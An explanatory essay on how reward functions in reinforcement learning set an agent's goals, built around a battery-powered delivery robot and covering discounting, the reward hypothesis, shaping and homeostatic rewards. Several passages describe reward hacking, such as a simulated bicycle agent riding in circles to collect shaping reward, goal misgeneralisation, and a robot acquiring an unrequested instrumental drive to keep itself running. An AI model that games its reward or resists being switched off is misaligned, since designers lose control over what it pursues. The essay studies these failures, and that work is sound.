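# How a reward function sets an agent's goals: task rewards and homeostatic rewards

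## Rewards, goals and the example robot

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program isn't shown the right action. It tries actions and receives numbers in return, and over many trials the learning algorithm shifts it towards actions that bring larger numbers. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way, and most of today's leading AI systems go through some reinforcement learning. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. A person has to supply it, or at least the means of making it, and it is the source of most of what can go right or wrong with the finished program's goals.

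### The basic terms

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. Strictly, a state describes the situation so fully that knowing the past would not help predict what comes next. Real agents often have less information than that (a robot in a corridor sees only what is in front of it), but the simple case, where the agent sees the full state, is enough here.

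A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be a list with one line per state for a small problem, but for a large one it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a form of search through possible policies for one that brings a high expected reward. The designer sets the reward used to compare policies but does not write the policy itself.

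The reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. A designer can write it by hand in a few lines of code. When nobody can write a formula for the desired behaviour, designers usually train a second neural network to predict how a person would rate the agent's behaviour, and use its predictions as the reward.

What the agent learns to make large is the return: the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so forth, the return is

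G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible returns.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. First, it keeps the return finite. Without discounting, an agent that runs forever could collect an infinite sum, and then no policy would beat any other. At γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 1 on every step forever has a return of 10. Second, discounting gives a higher return for reaching a reward sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the present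 step.

Murphy also interprets the discount factor γ as implying a 1 − γ chance that everything ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 suits an agent with about ten steps left. On any interpretation, γ is part of the goal the designer sets, so two designers who write the same reward function but choose different discount factors may well get different behaviour.

### Three things the word "goal" can mean

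The statement "the robot's goal is to deliver parcels" could describe three different things. It could describe what the designer wants. It could describe the reward function, which ranks all possible policies by their return and puts some policy at the top. Or it could describe what the trained robot's behaviour actually tends to bring about.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes nearly the same distinctions, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, without the mug or anything else being broken. The formula that the designer installs might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects, and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's behaviour once deployed could still differ from what the designer wants, because the formula has no term for a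 broken mug. The robot would not be penalised for setting the mug down hard enough to crack it, as long as it did so on time and in the right place.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the first two senses as r*, the designer's own preferences between outcomes, and r̂, the proxy reward that the agent optimises instead. Designers use a proxy because people's preferences are complex and hard to write down exactly. When an agent satisfies the proxy as written but doesn't do what the designer intended, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it specification gaming. The later sections use another common name, reward hacking.

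A trained agent can also go wrong when its reward function was correct. In goal misgeneralisation, as DeepMind (2022) defines it, the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. This can happen because training compares policies only in the situations it contains, and two policies can earn the same return there but behave differently elsewhere. After training, the reward function is usually no longer used, so the deployed agent runs on its policy alone and receives no reward that could correct it.

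Here, an agent pursues something if its behaviour keeps bringing that thing about when circumstances change. For example, if a corridor is blocked, the agent finds another way. This doesn't tell us whether the agent wants anything. Rudner and Toner's third level is observed behaviour, so what the agent pursues has to be inferred, and there are often several possible answers. The following sections cover where the designer's wish, the reward function's ranking and what the agent pursues differ.

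### Task rewards and homeostatic rewards

A task reward is a reward for achieving something in the outside world, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. A homeostatic reward is a reward for keeping one or more variables near a target level, called the setpoint. Being above the setpoint is as bad as being below it. The variables, such as battery charge or temperature, are typically part of the agent's internal state, meaning the state of its own body or machinery.

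*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines a homeostatic reward using the drive D, which measures how far the internal state is from its setpoints. The reward for an action is the amount by which D falls. A meal moves a hungry animal closer to its setpoint, so the reward is positive, but the same meal moves a full animal further away, so the reward is negative. By contrast, a task reward of 1 per parcel is the same for the thousandth parcel as for the first.

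Task rewards and homeostatic rewards are both reward functions, and the same learning algorithms work on both. Yoshida and colleagues object that standard reinforcement learning leaves the reward to the designer and offers little guidance on how to choose it, whereas a homeostatic reward follows from what the body needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) likewise treats the homeostatic parameters as fundamental to the agent's viability rather than arbitrary. This is convincing for blood sugar, but much less so for a robot that works equally well on a full battery and a half-full one, because the designer still has to choose the variable and its setpoint.

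The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1920s, the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar steady. The psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of motivation on it in 1943. In his theory, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) summarises it, drive is the mismatch between an animal's current internal state and a stable one, and animals act to reduce it, for instance by feeding to reduce hunger. A few years later, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made of four linked electrical units. When disturbed, the units switched their connections at random until the machine was stable again.

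Harry Klopf, an early figure in reinforcement learning, argued in 1982 that homeostasis, the reduction of deviations from a desired operating point, was too limited to explain intelligence. He proposed "heterostasis" instead, the maximisation of open-ended objectives. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) recount his argument and concede that the distinction can look empty, since adding a minus sign turns any minimisation into a maximisation. The distinction has some substance, though, because a deviation cannot fall below zero. An agent that has brought it to zero has nothing left to do, at least until the battery runs down again, while an agent with an open-ended objective never finishes. Klopf saw this stopping point as a weakness of homeostasis, but some people who work on AI safety now see it as an advantage.

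### Two uses of "homeostatic"

That change of heart has given the word a second use, and the two are easy to confuse.

In the older use, a homeostatic agent keeps its own body working. Yoshida and colleagues use the word this way, and so does *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which bases rewards on how well the agent maintains its internal states. The framework is named after interoception, the sensing of one's own internal condition. In the newer use, a homeostatic objective is any objective that sets a target level for a variable instead of treating more as better, whoever or whatever the variable belongs to. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, presents safety tests in small simulated worlds and applies the word to "bounded and biological objectives" alike. A bounded objective is one the agent can fully meet, after which more effort brings no further reward.

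A reward may be called homeostatic because it has a target level or because it concerns the agent's own body, but neither property implies the other. A robot that has to keep exactly twenty parcels on a shelf has a target level, but the shelf is not part of its body. If a robot's reward instead grows with every unit of charge it stores, the reward concerns the robot's own body but has no target level.

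The distinction matters when assessing arguments about homeostatic agents. The argument that such an agent has no use for excess depends on the shape of the reward, so it applies to the shelf as much as to the battery. The argument that such an agent looks after itself depends on whose variable the reward tracks. A reward for the state of its own battery gives an agent a direct incentive to keep itself running, while the shelf-keeping robot has that incentive only to the extent that it must be running to tend the shelf. Below, I use "homeostatic reward" for both cases and say whose variable it is where that makes a difference.

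### The robot

All the later sections use the example of a delivery robot with a battery. The battery has five levels, 0 to 4, and the robot's state is just the battery level. At each step the robot either delivers one parcel, which lowers the level by 1; charges, which raises it by 1 up to a maximum of 4; or rests, which leaves it unchanged. At level 0 the robot stops permanently. The table gives the battery level after each action.

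| Level now | Deliver (one parcel) | Charge | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | stopped | stopped | stopped |

The environment is deterministic, and another parcel is always waiting. A delivery that starts at battery level 1 succeeds, but it is the robot's last. The discount factor is 0.9. In the cases that have a setpoint, it is 3 rather than 4 so that the battery can be too full as well as too low.

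Level 0 is a terminal state. By the usual convention, which Murphy follows, a terminal state leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero forever. This matters when a reward function gives negative rewards, because zero forever may then be the best score available.

A policy for this robot is a choice of action at each of the four levels where it can still act. With three actions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 policies, few enough for a short program to try them all. One policy is to deliver at levels 4, 3 and 2 and charge at level 1. A robot that starts full and follows it delivers three parcels, then alternates between charging and delivering forever. Whether this policy is good depends on the reward function, which is not part of the robot's rules and is the only thing that changes throughout.

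The battery is part of the robot's body, but it formally belongs to the environment because the learning program can only raise or lower its charge through actions. The reward must also be calculated outside the agent, because if the agent could change its reward at will, the reward would no longer define a task.

Say, then, that the designer wants a steady delivery service: plenty of parcels, and a robot that nobody has to go and rescue. Getting from that wish to a working robot takes these steps, in this order:

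1. Check that a reward function can express the goal at all. (The claim that one always can is known as the reward hypothesis.)
2. Write the reward, either as payment for a task or as a condition for the agent to keep stable.
3. Choose between the two versions.
4. Train the agent and test what it pursues.
5. Judge the risk of leaving the reward as it is from then on.
6. Decide whether anybody can change the reward later, and who.

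## Checking that the goal can be written as a reward

The designer of the delivery robot wants many parcels delivered and no rescues. Training compares policies by a single number, the expected return, so before she writes a reward, she needs to know whether one can express that goal. Most people who work on reinforcement learning assume that it can. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, named this assumption the reward hypothesis in 2004. According to this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives at each step.

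As worded, the reward hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes it precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are full sequences of what happened and what the agent did. The designer's goal is then a ranking of possible working days. The ranking must also cover gambles, such as a coin flip between a good day and a bad one, because outcomes can depend on chance. Her preferences can concern things that only she sees, provided that she supplies the reward. A reward function expresses her goal if it ranks policies in the same order as she does.

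Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

### The five conditions

Completeness requires that, for every pair of histories, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. She breaks this condition if she cannot say how a day with ten extra parcels and one frightened visitor compares with an ordinary day. This is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, one more parcel would make her prefer the day that included it, but if she cannot compare the two days, one more parcel probably won't change that.

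Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. A committee can violate transitivity even if each member's preferences satisfy it. Say three managers vote on whether the robot should be fast, quiet or frugal. The first ranks these fast, quiet, frugal; the second quiet, frugal, fast; and the third frugal, fast, quiet. A majority then prefers fast to quiet, quiet to frugal, and frugal to fast, so no assignment of returns can reproduce the committee's preferences.

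Independence requires that if the designer prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. Quotas break this condition. Suppose that a shift lasts four steps, the robot starts full, and the designer wants as many parcels as possible provided that at most half of all shifts end in a rescue. If the robot delivers at every step, it delivers four parcels but runs flat and needs a rescue. If it delivers three times and then charges, it delivers three parcels and needs no rescue. The first plan breaks the quota, so she prefers the second. Now suppose a coin flip each morning determines whether the robot works or rests all day. The first plan averages two parcels with a rescue in half of all shifts, which is within the quota, and the second averages only 1.5, so she now prefers the first.

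Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained problems in general, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. To get a single reward, the designer would have to replace the quota with a fixed value for each rescue, and that reward would rank the two plans the same way with or without the coin.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is four parcels delivered, B is three parcels delivered, and C is an injured passer-by. If a designer accepts no chance of injury, however small, for an extra parcel, no such gamble exists, because any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C it is just A, which is better than B. A reward function can only give the injury a finite penalty, so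 the extra parcel is worth the risk when the probability of injury is low enough. I think this is the condition people are most likely to reject when they talk about safety, though anyone who lets a robot into a corridor with people has already accepted some risk.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same step before two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which can depend on that step but not on the futures. So the shared step can't reverse which future is preferred. A wish for variety breaks this condition. If the designer wants consecutive parcels to go to different floors, she wants the next parcel to go to the second floor if the last went to the first, and vice versa.

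The proof is short enough to follow. The first four conditions give every history h a utility u(h), such that the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let the reward r(t) be the utility of the single step t. The fifth condition then says, for any two futures A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

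If B is the empty history, u(B) is 0 and u(t, then B) is r(t), so

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Applying this rule again to A, and so on, gives the return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. A designer who fixes the discount factor at 0.9 in advance, as with the example robot, can express fewer goals than the theorem allows.

Failures of the fifth condition are often the easiest to fix. If a goal meets only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it is the change in the utility of the whole history, so calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened. Often remembering a small part of the history is enough. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variation strongly enough, she wants the agent to choose the opposite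 of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if its state includes the first reward.

### Tasks that no reward on states and actions can express

In practice, designers usually write rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. These are Markov rewards, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks they can express when the environment, its states and its discount factor are already fixed. They considered three definitions of a task:

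- A set of acceptable policies. All of them must earn the same return, and every other policy must earn less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies. The designer might call some excellent, some adequate and some unacceptable, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. An example is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty".

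For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose a second robot has two arms and shuttles between shelves A and B, using one arm at each shelf. Its designer wants the arms to wear evenly, so the robot should use a different arm at each shelf, but she doesn't mind which arm it uses where. Of the four policies, she accepts left-right and right-left but not left-left or right-right.

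The robot visits the shelves in the same order whatever it does, so every policy's return is a weighted sum of one reward at A and one at B. With γ = 0.9 and a start at A, the weights are about 5.26 and 4.74. Write L and R for the rewards for using the left and right arm, with the shelf as a subscript. The two acceptable policies together have a return of

5.26 × (L_A + R_A) + 4.74 × (L_B + R_B)

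The two acceptable policies have the same total return as the two unacceptable ones, because both pairs use the same four rewards in different combinations. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be higher too, so no choice of the four rewards can work. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from state to state doesn't help either.

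The designer can still get even wear in two ways. She could choose one of the two patterns and give a reward of 1 for using the left arm at A and 1 for using the right arm at B. Left-right is then the only optimal policy, and the arms wear evenly. She could also add the last arm used to the robot's state and give a reward of 1 each time the robot switches arms. With the original states, however, she cannot let the robot choose between the two patterns while ruling out the other two.

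Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a fully described, finite environment and a task, and either returns a reward function that expresses the task or correctly reports that none exists. It first computes how often each relevant policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming then finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, if any exist. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to check only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

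The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can take any value. If the designer may use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The algorithm also needs an exact description of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who isn't sure which environment the robot will work in may have no suitable reward to give it.

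They then tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Such an environment has 81 possible policies, as many as the example robot has. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed as a reward, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably harder to express than the tasks people actually want, because a person's acceptable policies usually have something in common.

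The example robot's goal can easily be written as a reward. Suppose the designer wants the robot to deliver at levels 4, 3 and 2 and charge at level 1. She can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot takes the prescribed action and 0 otherwise. A robot that starts full and follows this policy visits all four levels and receives 1 at every step, for a return of 10, and any other policy gets a lower return. But to write this reward, she must already know the right action at every level, so she has little need for reinforcement learning. The results on expressivity don't establish whether a simpler rule, such as one point per parcel, would produce the same policy.

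### Goals that cannot be traded against each other

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise a more philosophical objection to completeness, arguing that some goods may not be comparable at all. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they point out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice might also be comparable only in particular respects, as might a walk on the beach and a breakfast. A reward function puts all outcomes on one scale, so anyone who writes one assumes that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, whether or not they believe it.

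A defender can start by pointing out that the condition allows the designer to be indifferent and doesn't require her to state a precise exchange rate. It also applies only to what she wants from this agent. The designer of a delivery robot has to weigh parcels against rescues and wear, whose costs businesses compare every day, but she doesn't have to weigh happiness against justice.

A defender of using a single reward can also argue that the agent has to act. Bowling and colleagues consider a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer could give it three separate rewards, and researchers have shown that several rewards can express more than a single reward can. But whatever speed the taxi drives at strikes some balance between the three. If the designer doesn't set that balance, it will come from some other part of the system, perhaps a default that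 nobody chose.

I find this reply convincing about actions but not about preferences. Someone who cannot rank two job offers still takes one, but this doesn't show that she thought it better or that the two were equally good. An agent could likewise choose arbitrarily between options its designer cannot rank, or ask her each time. But once the designer has written a single reward, the agent will apply a trade-off she never endorsed, consistently and on a large scale. This matters little when the agent handles parcels, but much more when it handles a hospital's budget.

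The two sides are close. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan say that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and they credit it with much of the field's success. They ask designers to stay open to other ways of describing goals and to know which conditions they accept when they write a reward, and Bowling and colleagues list those conditions.

### Changes to the reward that leave the best policy alone

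If one reward function expresses a goal, so do many others. This is useful because a reward that expresses the goal perfectly may still be hard to learn from. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant office may wander for a long time before its first reward. The designer would like to add hints without changing which policy is best.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is always safe because it keeps the returns in the same order. For example, if a parcel earns ten points instead of one, and every other reward also grows tenfold, every return becomes ten times as large. Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order.

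Adding a constant to the reward at every step is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if the agent cannot end the episode. If every policy runs forever, an extra point per step adds 10 to every return at γ = 0.9, so the ranking stays the same. The example robot can stop itself by letting its battery run flat, so a constant would change the value of staying in operation. The section on homeostatic rewards describes the consequences.

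Rewarding progress towards a goal is riskier. Adding rewards like this to guide learning is called shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage from their work quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they at first rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal and did not penalise it for heading away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

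Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, to guide the agent there. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that goes straight to the goal, so collecting the added reward becomes a goal in itself.

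Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the remedy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, she adds to the ordinary reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state usually brings a bonus, and moving back costs the agent what it gained, adjusted for the delay. To see that this adds no preference, sum the added rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

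[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) and later states cancel in the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so over an endless run the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't change, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the full ranking of policies stays the same.

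The table compares the extra return the example robot gets from two kinds of hint when it starts at battery level 1. One hint gives the robot a point whenever its battery level rises. The other uses the battery level as the potential.

| Behaviour from level 1 | One point per rise in level | Potential equal to the level |
|---|---|---|
| Rest forever | 0 | −1 |
| Charge and deliver in turn, forever | 5.26 | −1 |
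| Deliver once and stop | 0 | −1 |

With the potential, charging from 1 to 2 earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and delivering from 2 to 1 earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. If the battery alternates between the two forever, the discounted sum is −1, the same as for resting or stopping. But with the simple bonus, the battery earns more by repeatedly going up and down, much as the bicycle agent earned more by riding in circles.

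If shaping ends when the episode ends, the final state must have a potential of 0, as level 0 does here. If the designer raised every potential by 1, including level 0's, shaping would subtract 1.1 from the robot's return for stopping but 2 for resting or alternating, so it would favour running flat.

Potentials can speed up learning considerably if they are good estimates of the best return achievable from each state. The exact returns would be ideal, but a designer who knew them would already have solved the problem. For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent's moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen gives the estimate that Ng and colleagues used, which is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

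Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A designer who knows the environment has more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. These results matter for writing a homeostatic reward because its usual form, drive reduction, closely resembles shaping.

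## Writing a reward for a task

The designer would rather express her goal in one short reward rule and leave the policy to training than prescribe an action for every battery level. When the goal is a task, she has four common options: reward success once, reward every unit of output, subtract reward for every step, or set a quota beyond which output earns no reward.

Researchers who build goal-driven software sort goals into four types, which differ in when the reward comes.

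| Type of goal | When the reward comes | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | When a certain state or change comes about | A parcel reaches its office |
| Approach | Whenever the agent gets closer to a state | The robot moves towards the office |
| Avoidance | While the agent stays or moves away from a state | The battery stays above 0 |
| Maintenance | While the agent stays close to a state | The battery stays near 3 |

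The first three types cover most task rewards. The fourth is a homeostatic reward, which the next section discusses. An approach reward is a hint about how to reach the goal, and it goes wrong if the agent isn't penalized for moving away, as happened with the bicycle that rode in circles. An avoidance reward alone achieves little, because the example robot can keep its battery above 0 forever by resting. Designers therefore usually add it to another reward as a penalty.

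### Rewarding success alone

The simplest task reward is 1 on success and 0 at every other step. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook recommends this approach, advising designers to use the reward to convey what the agent should achieve, not how. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes this advice and observes that designers seldom follow it. Even the textbook departs from it in one example, which adds a bonus for exploring to the ordinary reward.

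But the first success can take a long time. If it requires ten particular actions in a row and the agent picks among three actions at random, it succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts. Until then every attempt earns 0, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish attempts that nearly succeeded from those that came nowhere close. Designers therefore turn to shaping, usually by trying a reward, watching what the agent learns and adjusting the reward. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

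### One point per parcel

The designer wants a continuing service, so she gives the robot 1 for each parcel and 0 for everything else. At levels 2, 3 and 4 the robot does best to deliver, since a parcel now is worth more than the same parcel after a charge. At level 1 it has two options worth comparing:

- Deliver and stop for good. The robot gets one parcel's reward, so the return is 1.
- Charge and deliver alternately, forever. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so the return is γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ²).

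The second option is better if γ/(1 − γ²) > 1, or equivalently γ² + γ > 1, which holds when γ exceeds (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. At γ = 0.9 the second option is worth 4.74, so the robot charges. A reward of one point per parcel therefore produces the policy the designer intended.

The reward has no term for the battery, yet the best policy keeps the robot charged. Delivering parcels is the robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Staying charged is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery. Nobody specified this second goal. It follows from the reward, the discount factor and the way the battery works, and it would also follow if the task were sorting post or watering plants. The comparison with homeostatic rewards covers what this means for switching such a robot off.

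A more short-sighted robot has no such goal. At γ = 0.5, alternating is worth only 0.67, so the robot delivers its last parcel and stops in the corridor. The two robots have the same reward function, and if they start fully charged, they behave identically for three deliveries before one charges and the other runs out of power. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Brad Knox, a co-author of the survey, lists discounting as a separate source of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial-and-error design.

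The threshold also depends on the environment. Suppose the designer buys a cheaper charger that takes n steps to raise the battery by one level. Charging at level 1 is then better than taking the last parcel immediately only if γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ is greater than 1. With the same reward function and γ = 0.9, the robot still charges when n is 6, but when n is 7 it takes the last parcel and stops instead of recharging.

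If the designer doesn't want to depend on this, she can put the goal in the reward by adding a penalty for running flat. For the robot with γ = 0.5, any penalty above a third of a parcel is enough, because delivering and stopping is then worth less than 0.67.

A penalty per step is riskier. Designers use it to make agents hurry, and it works when success is the only way to end the episode, as in Klassen's row of positions. The delivery robot can also end the episode by running flat. Suppose each parcel still earns 1 but every step in operation carries a penalty of 0.5. From level 1, alternating forever is worth 4.74 − 5 = −0.26 at γ = 0.9, while delivering once and stopping is worth 0.5. The robot now runs itself flat as soon as it can do so for a net gain. This change happens at a penalty of about 0.415 per step, and a designer who raised the penalty gradually to make the robot faster would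 see no warning beforehand.

### A quota of three parcels

An office might need only three parcels. The designer then gives a reward of 1 for each of the first three deliveries and 0 for any more. The designer also adds the number delivered so far to the robot's state, because the best action at a given battery level now depends on whether the robot has delivered the third parcel. The table shows the best plan from each starting battery level at γ = 0.9.

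| Starting level | Best plan | Return | Level after the third parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Deliver three times | 2.71 | 1 |
| 3 | Deliver three times | 2.71 | 0 |
| 2 | Deliver, charge, deliver, deliver | 2.54 | 0 |
| 1 | Charge, deliver, charge, deliver, deliver | 2.29 | 0 |

Before it meets the quota, the robot charges only when it couldn't finish otherwise. At level 1 with two parcels to go, it charges, because otherwise it would run flat before it could deliver the second. With one parcel to go, it delivers at once and stops for good, since charging first would only delay the last reward. So the quota robot needs a rescue every time unless it starts with a full battery.

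The robot that starts with a full battery meets the quota at level 1, and every action after that has a reward of 0. Resting, charging and delivering a fourth parcel therefore all have a return of 0, even though the fourth delivery would run the battery flat. The robot's choice will depend on how the program breaks ties or on habits left over from training. A designer who wants it to rest has to give resting a higher return than the other actions, for example by setting the reward to -0.01 for each delivery and each charge and leaving it at 0 for resting.

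The rescues are also easy to prevent. From level 3, charging before the last delivery lowers that delivery's reward from 0.81 to 0.73, so a penalty for running flat of just over a tenth of a parcel's reward makes the robot charge first.

Quotas at work usually renew. If the office needs three parcels every ten steps, a robot that survives the first round can earn reward in later ones, which together add about 1.45 to its return if it starts each round fully charged. That is far more than the 0.08 it loses by charging before its last delivery, so it keeps itself running even without a penalty. A quota removes this instrumental goal only if it applies once, so a designer who hopes a quota will make an agent indifferent to its own future should check that the counter never resets.

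### When the goal is a poor reward to learn from

So far the robot's policy has been calculated, so the weaknesses of the learning algorithm haven't mattered. But most agents have to discover by trial and error that a charger is useful, and for them a reward that specifies the goal exactly may be a bad one to learn from.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as a search problem. Their interest was in animals, whose rewards for eating or playing serve reproduction only indirectly. They separate fitness, a score for an agent's whole life, from reward, which is what the agent learns from. Let h be the full history of a particular learner adapting to an environment under the reward r, and F(h) its fitness. The optimal reward function is the r, out of a given set of candidates, that maximises

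E[F(h)]

where E is the average over the environments the agent may find itself in. The learner is part of the definition, so two learners with the same goal can have different optimal rewards.

They tried this in a small simulated world that later researchers have used repeatedly. It is a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps the agent from being hungry for one step, but only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which comes back with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry, so water adds nothing to it directly. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, with γ = 0.99, and each life lasted 75,000 steps. The food and water were in different corners from one life to the next, so the reward could not encode their location.

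A reward in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards. The obvious candidate, a positive number when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Few people would have written this reward by hand. The two negative numbers matter most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Being thirsty as well as hungry lowers the reward by a further 0.04, and fitness peaked at this penalty. Every reward that beat the best reward that didn't depend on thirst penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent stayed near the water and ate too little.

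Singh and colleagues suggest that the eat-only reward failed because it was never negative. Their agent started with all its estimates close to 0. With a slightly negative reward, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, which pushes it to explore. Without that push, the agent may wander for a long time before it eats at all.

In a second world, the food was in two boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 rewards still favoured opening boxes, so the agent spent those steps opening them and could eat as soon as food appeared. Under the best reward based on fitness alone, it had to start learning at that point.

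The search for such a reward is now known as the optimal reward problem, after work by Sorg and colleagues in 2010. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that the problem arises because the agent's limited reasoning makes it do worse at the task when it optimises the task's own reward than when it optimises a substitute. An agent that could work out the best policy from the start would not need a substitute.

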